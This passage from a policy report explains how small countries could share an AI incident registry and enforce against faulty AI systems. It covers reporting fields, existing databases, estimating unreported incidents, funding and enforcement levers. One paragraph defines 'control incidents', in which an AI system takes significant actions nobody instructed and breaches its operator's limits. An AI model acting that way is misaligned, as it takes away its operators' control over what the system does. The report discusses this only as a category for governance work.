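The registry sends an *alert* to all ten regulators on 16 May, and they forward it to their hospitals. The alert lists all the version's brand names, the number of reports, and a description of the failure and the misleading green light. It also includes a note that the cause is unknown and advice for staff to test the alarm by hand after every restart. The supplier has had 24 hours to correct factual errors but cannot block the alert. Three reports are enough to justify this advice because the test takes little effort. Advice to switch the alarm off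 would need better evidence, because patients would lose its protection.

For *follow-up*, each regulator replies within 30 days with the number of hospitals that use version 2.6, any similar failures and the action taken. Each regulator decides under its own law whether to inspect the supplier. The registry closes the case only after the supplier has issued a repair and at least one hospital has tested it.

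### The minimum fields

Perset and colleagues took 88 possible items of information from four databases and classification schemes, then reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. The name and version of the system, the country and the date are optional.

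This makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, because a patient can't be expected to know a version number. But a report could meet all seven requirements and say only that a chatbot somewhere gave dangerous medical advice. Nobody could match it with other reports or use it to send a useful warning. A valid report about a medicine must include an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, so it always identifies the product.

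Perset and colleagues expressly allow other registries to make more fields mandatory. A shared registry should require more fields from companies and regulators while still accepting shorter reports from the public.

| Field | OECD framework | Use in a shared registry |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Mandatory | Lets an analyst understand the event |
| Link between system and incident | Mandatory | Separates faults from misuse and human error |
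| Submitter and role | Mandatory | Allows questions; stays hidden from companies |
| Supporting material | Mandatory | Allows checks |
| Severity and harm type | Mandatory | Decides what to read first |
| Product name and version | Optional | Matches reports from different countries |
| Developer and deployer | Optional | Shows whom to warn |
| Date and country | Optional | Reveals duplicates and the spread of a fault |
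| Number of people affected | Optional | Allows small harms to be added up |
| Action taken | Optional | Tells others what has worked |
| Underlying model | No separate field | Connects different products with one fault |
| Language in use | No separate field | Reveals faults limited to one language |
| Dates of discovery and reporting | No separate field | Shows how long a fault went unnoticed |
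| National case number | No separate field | Leads back to the full file |

Common fields are of limited use if countries fill them in differently. Hoefer describes how the US guidance of October 2026 separates cybersecurity incidents from "control incidents", a distinction other countries may not make. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source, because it takes significant actions nobody instructed and so breaches its operator's limits. If an attacker tricks the system into misbehaving, the guidance doesn't treat that primarily as a control incident. One country might file such a case under hacking and another under loss of control, and an analyst who searched only one category would miss the other country's reports. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards for AI incidents exist yet. Until they do,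 the registry can give clerks 20 practice cases each year and compare their answers.

### Registries that already exist

The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review submissions before adding them. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The pace has increased since then. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, an increase of at least 210 in three and a half months.

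Those quarterly figures depend partly on when editors have time. For example, Incident 1824, which the database's front page featured in November 2026, is a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022. The database also mixes different kinds of event. For their study of failures, Mumtaz and colleagues started with 1,123 relevant incidents and excluded about half as malicious misuse or misinformation. A regulator looking for faulty products would need to filter the database similarly.

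The November front page also included a Slovenian medical chamber's warning about a fake video of a surgeon and a Japanese city's notice about a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall, so the database is not limited to English sources. But somebody has to publish an account of an incident before an editor or submitter can find and understand it, and hardly anyone writes an article about a single refused loan.

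The OECD's monitor depends even more on the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Another model writes the summary from three articles and checks the ten most similar existing entries for duplicates. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage, such as reports of a court ruling, is likely to appear as a separate event, so the same incident could be counted twice.

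The monitor takes its articles from "reputable international news outlets", so a fault that only a district newspaper covers will probably not appear. Language models also tend to work best in English, so the monitor may miss more incidents reported in languages with little written material online. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit reports directly, based on the 29 fields, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

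Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor recorded 435 entries in one month at the start of 2026 and has averaged above 300 a month recently. At 300 a month, the monitor would add 3,600 entries a year, about ten times the 362 that the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. The OECD's count is higher mostly because it also includes events that could have caused harm and uses software to sort entries.

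India's planned penalty-free national database could cover 1.4 billion people and more than 20 official languages, so it might reveal patterns that a small country could find only by pooling reports with many neighbours. But the guidelines describing it can't require companies to submit reports. Bangladesh or Nepal could ask to contribute reports, but they would then depend on Indian officials for access to the results.

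Sharing incident reports between governments is still mostly a proposal. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on categories and on the information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. Wong wants to include failures and near misses that users notice, because most current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Including user reports would suit countries that have many users but no frontier developers.

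EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary exchange that would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Norway and Finland announced further talks between experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Twelve days later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Sierra Leone signed alongside richer states such as France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but Singapore did not. The declaration concentrates on serious cyber and control incidents and on warning signs of serious harm. A registry limited to these would probably leave out the lender's refused applicants.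 Small states that join the talks should ask for a category for unfair decisions, since credit-scoring and welfare systems may affect far more of their people.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A registry can use two separate lists to estimate how many incidents it has missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

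Assume that a country has one list of 40 AI incidents from companies and another of 60 from a consumer group, and that 12 incidents appear on both. The companies' list contains 12 of the consumer group's 60, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all incidents, then its 40 entries are a fifth of the total:

- estimated total: 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200
- incidents on at least one list: 40 + 60 − 12 = 88
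- incidents on neither list: 200 − 88 = 112

Because the calculation rests on an overlap of only 12, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between roughly 140 and 320.

A larger error can arise if the lists are not independent. Suppose both the companies and the consumer group are more likely to record an incident that has been in the news. The following figures, also assumed, produce the same two lists.

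| | True number | Companies' list | Consumer group's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Not in the news | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The country had 440 incidents, more than twice the estimate, and 352 of them are on neither list. Publicity put the same cases on both lists, which inflated the overlap and made the lists look more complete than they were. Calculating each row separately and adding the results gives the right total here (20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, and 20 × 40 ÷ 2 = 400). But an analyst can do this only after noticing that publicity matters, and an overlap of two incidents is a very weak basis for an estimate.

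Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If companies mostly report hospital incidents and the consumer group mostly hears about loans, the two lists will share few cases. An overlap of four would produce an estimate of 600, even if the true number were 200. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If 12 incidents are on both lists but a clerk recognises only eight because the lists use different product names for the other four, the estimate rises to 300.

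Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would almost certainly underestimate the number of incidents, because both depend heavily on published accounts. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as hospital complaint files or a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen loan applicants. Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Even then, the regulator should give the result as a range and use it mainly to decide where to look for unreported cases.

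### Who runs the registry and who pays

Companies will be wary of sending candid reports to the office that can fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares systems run by regulators with systems run by other government agencies. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons with others, including the regulator. A shared AI registry can do the same if its host has no power to punish anyone. Legally required reports still go to the national regulator first, because it needs to know who sent them.

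A regional organisation or a university should host the registry rather than the ministry of one member state, because the other members may hesitate to send that ministry details of failures in their own hospitals or police forces. A foundation like the one in Uppsala could also work, if the members appoint its board. At least two members should keep a full copy of the data so that it survives a political quarrel or the host's bankruptcy.

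A registry shared by ten countries would cost each an average of US$10,000 a year, a fifth of the price assumed earlier for one full audit. This assumes that each country sends 100 reports a year and that each report takes two hours to process, for a total of 2,000 hours, or 250 working days. Two analysts who each work 200 days a year could process the reports and have 150 days left between them to look for patterns. The analysts would cost US$30,000 each, and software, translation and hosting would cost another US$40,000, bringing the total to US$100,000 a year. Larger economies could pay more, and the poorest could pay nothing.

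A shared registry needs money every year, which is harder to raise than a single sum. The AI Incident Database asks visitors for donations. After it had collected incidents for eight years, *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) began a series of posts in January 2026 about its funding needs. The Uppsala centre has a steadier income because drug companies and others pay to use its dictionary of medicines. An AI registry could eventually sell its product list to insurers and large buyers of software. Until then, members should commit to three years of fees at a time. The registry shouldn't sell companies early access to reports.

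### Who can read the reports, and how rivals could misuse them

Regulators in member states need the whole shared record. Auditors and researchers can apply for records with any details that might identify people removed, and the public can see alerts, closed cases and yearly totals. A supplier should be able to read what others report about its product, so that it can repair the fault or dispute the facts, but it should not learn who reported it.

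A competitor of the credit-scoring supplier could file ten invented complaints about the supplier, or quote genuine ones in its own advertising. The registry can reduce the risk of invented complaints by checking that the reporter, or the organisation named in the report, uses the product. It should also look for groups of similar reports that arrive together. Language models make it easy to write fifty complaints in different styles, so the number of reports alone should never trigger an alert. The registry should note on every public entry that a report is not a finding of fault. Members can also make it an offence to file a report that the sender knows to be false, provided the law protects people who are honestly mistaken.

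Governments can misuse the data too. A report that a neighbour's hospitals run software with an unrepaired security flaw is useful to an attacker, so the registry should give the affected organisations time to install the fix before sharing technical details more widely. A government may also hold back reports about its own welfare or police systems. Citizens and journalists should therefore be able to report directly to the registry, which can mark the case as unconfirmed and ask the national regulator to respond.

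### When the count goes up

Suppose a country had 200 incidents last year and companies reported 20 percent of them, so the registry received 40 reports. This year the country had 150 incidents, but better forms and a fine for not reporting raised the share reported to 40 percent, so the registry received 60 reports. A newspaper could truthfully write that reported AI incidents rose by half, although actual incidents fell by a quarter.

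The growth in the public databases is hard to interpret for the same reason. More people use AI, and journalists write more about it. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a talk at a January 2026 conference on the OECD's data from the same monitor, reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable.

The share of news events is a better guide than the raw count, but it still measures what journalists choose to cover. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others lose it or come and go. Coverage of a theme can fall because the harm has become rarer or because journalists no longer consider it newsworthy.

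A registry has information that news monitors lack, which can help regulators distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in reporting. If near misses rise while serious injuries stay level, companies are probably reporting more. A shorter delay between events and their reports also suggests more reporting. If deaths and serious injuries rise faster than a system's number of users, the system is more likely to have become more dangerous, because severe harm is harder to hide and its reporting changes less from year to year.

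Members should agree before the first yearly report not to rank countries by their number of incidents. A ranking would put the most honest reporters at the bottom, and an embarrassed minister could improve the country's position by telling officials to send fewer reports. It would be more useful to publish how many reports each member sent per million people and how quickly it answered alerts. The registry's staff would call any member that sent nothing all year and could ask whether it needs help with the forms.

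## Turning findings and reports into enforcement

An audit report or a registry alert doesn't oblige the lender to change anything. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU has one that can act on its own findings. A regulator with few staff therefore has to work out who controls something the company needs, and give them evidence they can use.

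### Seven levers

| Lever | Whom it reaches | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Banks, hospitals, telecoms firms | A supervisor willing to act | Doesn't reach the developer |
| Purchasing conditions | Suppliers to government, including foreign ones | Terms in the contract before signing | Doesn't cover private use |
| Funding conditions | Projects paid for by donors and development banks | The funder's agreement | The funder may prefer silence |
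| Publication | Companies that could lose customers | Evidence that would survive a libel claim | Weak if customers have no alternative |
| Suspension of a use | Any deployer in the country | A legal power and a fallback | Can remove a useful service |
| Fine | Companies with local assets | Proof that would survive an appeal | Hard to collect abroad |
| Foreign regulator's order | Developers abroad | A domestic law that recognises the order | Another state sets the priorities |

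The lender's licence is probably the quickest of these to use. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on general-purpose AI written for the financial sector. None is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies that can enforce them. Those 15 make up more than a quarter of all the enforceable guidance in the twenty jurisdictions. A bank is already registered with its supervisor and meets the supervisor's officials regularly, so if it ignores a guidance note, it can expect a question at the next meeting. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 note on AI is formally guidance, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. This evidence concerns who issued the documents, and nobody has measured how many banks comply.

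The AI regulator could draft a one-page letter for the central bank to send to every lender, requiring a version log and a yearly comparison of approval rates between regions. Health and telecoms authorities could send similar letters to the firms they license. A central bank may care more about bad loans than about unfair refusals, so the two offices should agree in writing how soon the bank will answer a referral.

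*Purchasing conditions* can influence a foreign supplier that has no licence for the regulator to revoke. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets that require testing before release and again after a major model update. The guideline creates no legal duty and applies only to companies that sell to the state. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Governments should write the conditions into the contract in countries where companies don't read guidance this way.

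The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) proposes terms for African states that buy AI-enabled weapons, and most of them would also suit the purchase of a welfare system. The supplier would provide its test evidence and report incidents and important changes. The buyer would verify the system at delivery and after updates, and could suspend or end the contract if a claim proved false. Holding back part of the price makes such terms easier to enforce. If a ministry buys a chatbot for US$500,000 and withholds 20 percent until the system passes a test six months after launch (both figures assumed), the supplier stands to lose US$100,000 if the system fails, and the ministry can keep the money without going to court.

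*Funding conditions* work similarly. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, about a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated US$350–600 million a year for AI in development, and none of them makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to require it, pay for it from the project's budget, and guarantee publication in the contract before anyone knows the findings. They point out that compliance with rules on open access to research passed 80 percent once funders tied it to grant payments. But the institution that funded the child-welfare model requested the audit of it, and that audit remains unpublished. A project's findings can embarrass its funder, so the loan agreement should also require that the regulator receive the report directly.

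*Publication* requires few resources and is sometimes enough. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. *Suspension* stops harm fastest, and the regulator should keep it narrow, for example by forbidding the lender to refuse self-employed applicants automatically while leaving the rest of the system running. *Fines* suit breaches that are easy to prove, such as a late incident report or a missing log, because punishment is then likely enough for a modest fine to deter them.

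When a developer is based abroad, the regulator may have to rely on another authority's order. The EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a state could record its serious incidents under the categories in the EU's code of practice and share the records with the Office. But the Office has its own priorities and too few staff, and a company could obey its order in Europe while changing nothing elsewhere. National law should therefore let the regulator suspend the same product at home unless the company shows that its local version or use is different.

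### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands relied on factory audits for years before a series of disasters in South Asia. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan killed more than 250 people. A few weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had issued the factory a certificate indicating high standards of fire safety, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. An industry audit scheme had also identified no safety risks at two factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

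TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited Phantom Apparel, a producer in the Rana Plaza complex, a few months before the building collapsed. *More for show than safety*, by the Berlin legal organisation ECCHR, argues that the audit missed child labour and forced overtime, but accepts that checking the building's structure may not have been part of the job. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that survivors and campaigners complained to the German authorities in 2016 and that the process took two years.

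A buyer can also ignore a good audit. The University of Aberdeen's *Social audits and modern slavery* reports that an audit by the American retailer Walmart flagged violations at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh. Walmart kept buying from the factory until a fire there killed 112 workers in 2012.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and trade unions signed after the Rana Plaza collapse, changed the consequences of inspection findings. Independent engineers inspected the factories. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs and had to stop buying from those that refused, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. Just Style reported that the Accord also published each factory's progress and a list of non-compliant suppliers.

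Inspectors soon found more than 80,000 hazards, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By 2017, factories had fixed or reported fixing 77 percent of the problems from the first inspections (Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017)). Later that year the figure was 81 percent, but only 107 factories had completed all of those repairs (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*). The Accord then covered more than 1,600 factories, and life-threatening faults remained (FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*).

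A successor body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now does the inspections. By 30 June 2026, the inspections had produced 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories (RMG Sustainability Council, 2026). Factories said they had corrected 88 percent of these, and inspectors had verified corrections for 81 percent, which leaves about 30,000 findings without a verified repair. The programme has also spread to Pakistan and includes safety training and a complaints system (International Accord, *Quarterly Aggregate Report*, 2024).

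These are large numbers of repairs, but they don't show how many lives the Accord saved, because there was no comparable group of factories outside it. The Accord also left out boilers, and began a pilot to inspect them only after one exploded at the Multifabs factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* adds that TÜV Rheinland had inspected Multifabs but didn't mention the Accord's public findings about the factory.

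The repairs were also expensive. The Accord arranged for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, to offer loans, and in 2017 the Accord launched direct financial support for factories that had not finished their repairs (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*). The Accord also faced political difficulty and needed a deal with the manufacturers' association to continue for a 281-day transition period.

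The Accord is hard to copy for AI because the buyers often have less power. Foreign brands could force repairs because Bangladeshi factories needed their orders, but an AI buyer is often a small lender or ministry dealing with a powerful foreign supplier. The closest equivalents to the brands are development banks, donors and groups of governments that buy together. If ten health ministries used the same hospital alarm, they could agree not to renew their contracts until the supplier had repaired the restart fault at every hospital.

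### Is funded demand what is missing?

Eticas argues that auditing skills follow funded demand. One of Dias's interviewees lends this some support, saying that the companies assessing their AI in these countries are mainly those with international clients, because of rules such as the EU's. In its assessments, Eticas also found willing teams that got no reward for fixing faults, such as a certificate or an advantage in bidding for contracts.

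Funded audits can still fail to protect people, as three cases show. The garment industry had plenty of paid audits before Rana Plaza. Gujarat's factories paid for pollution audits, and many of the readings were false. The child-welfare audit had a funder and competent auditors, but it was shelved.

Skill shortages are also harder to fix than the argument implies. Dias describes certification bodies without staff for AI work, training that few people can afford, and specialists who emigrate. A new budget can't fix these problems within a year. It can fund an audit of the lender fairly quickly, because a statistician can learn the work on a few real cases, but a team able to examine a frontier model will take longer to build.

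Requiring and funding audits through government purchasing contracts is a good place to start, provided each contract specifies who chooses the auditor, who publishes the report and what happens if the system fails. A government that can manage only one new requirement should apply it to the AI systems it already buys, because it can refuse to pay for them.

### More inspections in Gujarat

A regulator that gets more money may want to inspect everyone more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested this with Gujarat's pollution board and overlapped with the experiment on auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 plants to extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of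 another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers. The board's staff could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose. The board reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters, so many of the extra visits probably had no consequence.

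Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the board chose its targets. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In the model, inspections the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That ratio comes from a simulation based on the experiment, and the researchers did not test it directly on a second group of plants. The board still had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

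Better information could also help regulators choose where to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used a machine-learning method to estimate where inspections by the US workplace safety agency prevent the most injuries. It found that by choosing sites this way, the agency could avert 66 percent more injuries at the places it inspects, at no extra cost.

India has since moved towards fixed schedules. After a tribunal found that violations had gone unchecked for lack of inspections, the inspection interval for the 17 most polluting categories of industry fell from three years to three months, according to Down To Earth's *NGT noted large-scale violations of environmental norms by industries, which went unchecked*. A fixed schedule makes it harder for inspectors to neglect a plant or skip a friend's, but it also makes them visit many plants they have good reason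 to think are clean.

### Choosing the next inspection

A small AI regulator can combine the two approaches with a written score that its inspectors may overrule for a stated reason. The weights here are assumptions:

score = severity × (audit points + incident points + refusal points)

- *Severity* is 1 for inconvenience, 2 for loss of money or rights, and 3 for death or serious injury.
- *Audit points* are 0 for a system that passed, 1 for one that nobody has audited, 2 for a serious fault with repairs on schedule, and 3 if the repairs are late.
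- *Incident points* are 0 if there were none or the company reported and repaired them on time, 1 if it reported on time but repairs continue, and 3 if someone else revealed the incident.
- *Refusal points* are 0 for full access, 1 for a partial refusal with a good reason, and 3 for a refusal without one.

A fault that appears in both an audit and an incident report counts once, under the heading that gives more points. Companies that report and repair faults quickly get no incident points, so they aren't inspected for reporting honestly.

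Suppose a regulator has three cases open. The lender has a serious audit finding, and its repairs are on schedule. A private hospital's alarm passed its audit but later failed after a restart. The hospital reported the failure on time, and staff now test the alarm by hand while the supplier works on a repair. A telecoms firm uses AI to block phone numbers it suspects of fraud. Nobody has audited that system, 40 customers have complained that it cut them off wrongly, and the firm has refused to hand over its logs and given no reason.

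| | Telecoms firm | Lender | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Audit points | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Incident points | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal points | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The inspector goes to the telecoms firm. If the rule had counted only audit findings and companies' own reports, that firm would have scored 2 and come last, so hiding its logs would have helped it avoid inspection. If it hands them over now, its score falls to 8, still the highest. The order of the lender and the hospital is less certain, because a small change in the weights would reverse it. Any report of a possible immediate danger to life should bypass the score and get an answer the same day.

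A regulator that can make ten inspections a year could choose seven by score, two on its inspectors' judgement and one at random. It should record what inspectors find under each method. One random visit a year will not reveal much, but ten countries with the same rule could compare a hundred inspections, ten of them random. If inspectors keep finding worse faults on the visits they chose than on those chosen by score, the regulator should let them choose more of the visits.

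### A ladder of responses

Once an inspection confirms a problem, the response should depend on the harm and on how the company behaves. The deadlines in this ladder are suggestions.

| Step | Response | When to use it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written question | A record is missing or figures don't match | 10 working days |
| 2 | Repair plan with a named manager | The regulator has confirmed a fault | 30 days |
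| 3 | Public notice and a repeat test at the company's expense | The company missed a date or refused access | 14 days |
| 4 | Fine, withheld payment or new licence condition | The company still hasn't acted | Set in the order |
| 5 | Limit on part of the use | Serious harm is continuing | Immediate |
| 6 | Suspension of the whole use, or end of the contract | A limit wouldn't prevent the harm | Immediate, with a review |

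A company that misses a deadline moves up a step unless an official writes down why it shouldn't. This saves a small office from negotiating every delay and lets companies predict what will happen if they don't respond. Cases of continuing harm go straight to step 5, however cooperative the company is.

For the telecoms firm, the regulator starts at step 1 and demands its logs. If the firm doesn't answer within ten working days, the regulator publishes the refusal and asks the telecoms authority for a licence condition requiring a person to check every block. The lender needs steps 2 and 5 together: it gets 30 days for its repair plan, and a loan officer decides every application from a self-employed person until the lender passes a repeat test. The hospital already tests its alarm by hand, so the regulator can stay at step 2 and focus on the supplier's repair date.

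### When a supplier threatens to leave

A supplier may prefer to leave a small market rather than meet the regulator's demands. That could be good if its product is harmful and an alternative exists. But if it supplies the only hospital alarm in the country, patients may lose more than they gain. Before suspending a system, the regulator should ask the deployer what it would use the next day. A lender can go back to loan officers, though decisions will take longer. A hospital with too few nurses may need several months to prepare to work without the system.

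Suppliers are less likely to leave over requirements that are easy to meet, such as providing copies of the documents they already give European customers. The Future Society recommends that African states agree on common purchasing conditions, which would spread the cost of checks and give buyers more leverage when suppliers are scarce.

Trade pressure is harder to resist. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act provoked tariff threats, and expects that developing countries with similar rules could face the same threats and be less able to withstand them, because they have less economic power and often depend on foreign aid. A regulator can lower the risk by placing duties on local deployers and asking for the same evidence for foreign and domestic products. Purchasing rules that favour local suppliers are easier to attack as protectionism, and Schwab and colleagues found no such rules in the twenty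 jurisdictions they studied. These measures will not protect a regulator if its own government puts a trade deal ahead of the lender's applicants.

### Laws that block evidence

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act can prevent American companies from giving foreign authorities people's messages, photos or stored documents, even if anonymized. According to Dias, a foreign authority needs a legal assistance treaty or an agreement under the US CLOUD Act to get them. If a government chatbot runs on a company's servers in the United States, the regulator might therefore be unable to get the conversations from the company. The ministry that uses the chatbot should keep its own copy of them, protected by national privacy law.

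Domestic law can be an obstacle too. Data protection law and regional rules against moving data abroad forced AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, to use expensive methods that keep data on local devices. Dias reports that removing names could have protected privacy equally well for much less money. Legislators can add a narrow exception for official audits that limits who sees the records and sets a deadline for the auditor to delete them. Until they do, an auditor can work on the lender's premises and take away only the totals.

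### Due process and corruption

A small regulator has to avoid losing many appeals, so it should give the company the evidence and time to answer before imposing a fine, and explain its reasons afterwards. In an emergency it can act first, but the order should expire after, say, 14 days unless a more senior official or a court confirms it. The regulator should also limit its response to what the evidence supports. For example, the lender's approval ratio for self-employed applicants could support a fine, but its overall approval ratio was too uncertain.

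Freedom to choose targets helped Gujarat's inspectors find the worst polluters, but it also lets an official take money to spare a company or demand money by threatening a visit. To make this harder, one official can calculate the scores and another can inspect, with every override recorded. The state's audit office can repeat a few randomly chosen inspections and ask why a company stayed on a low step after missing its deadlines. Fines should go to the treasury, because a regulator that keeps them has a reason to look for companies that can pay instead of those that do the most harm.

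Political pressure on the regulator is most likely when a ministry deploys the system. The AI regulator may be unable to fine the welfare department for refusing to repair its system, and a minister may be able to replace the regulator's director. Publication of the findings, a court complaint by the affected families, and a development bank's refusal to release its next payment may achieve more than any order from the regulator. The regulator should send its evidence to the department, the audit office and the funder at the same time, so that no single official can suppress it.
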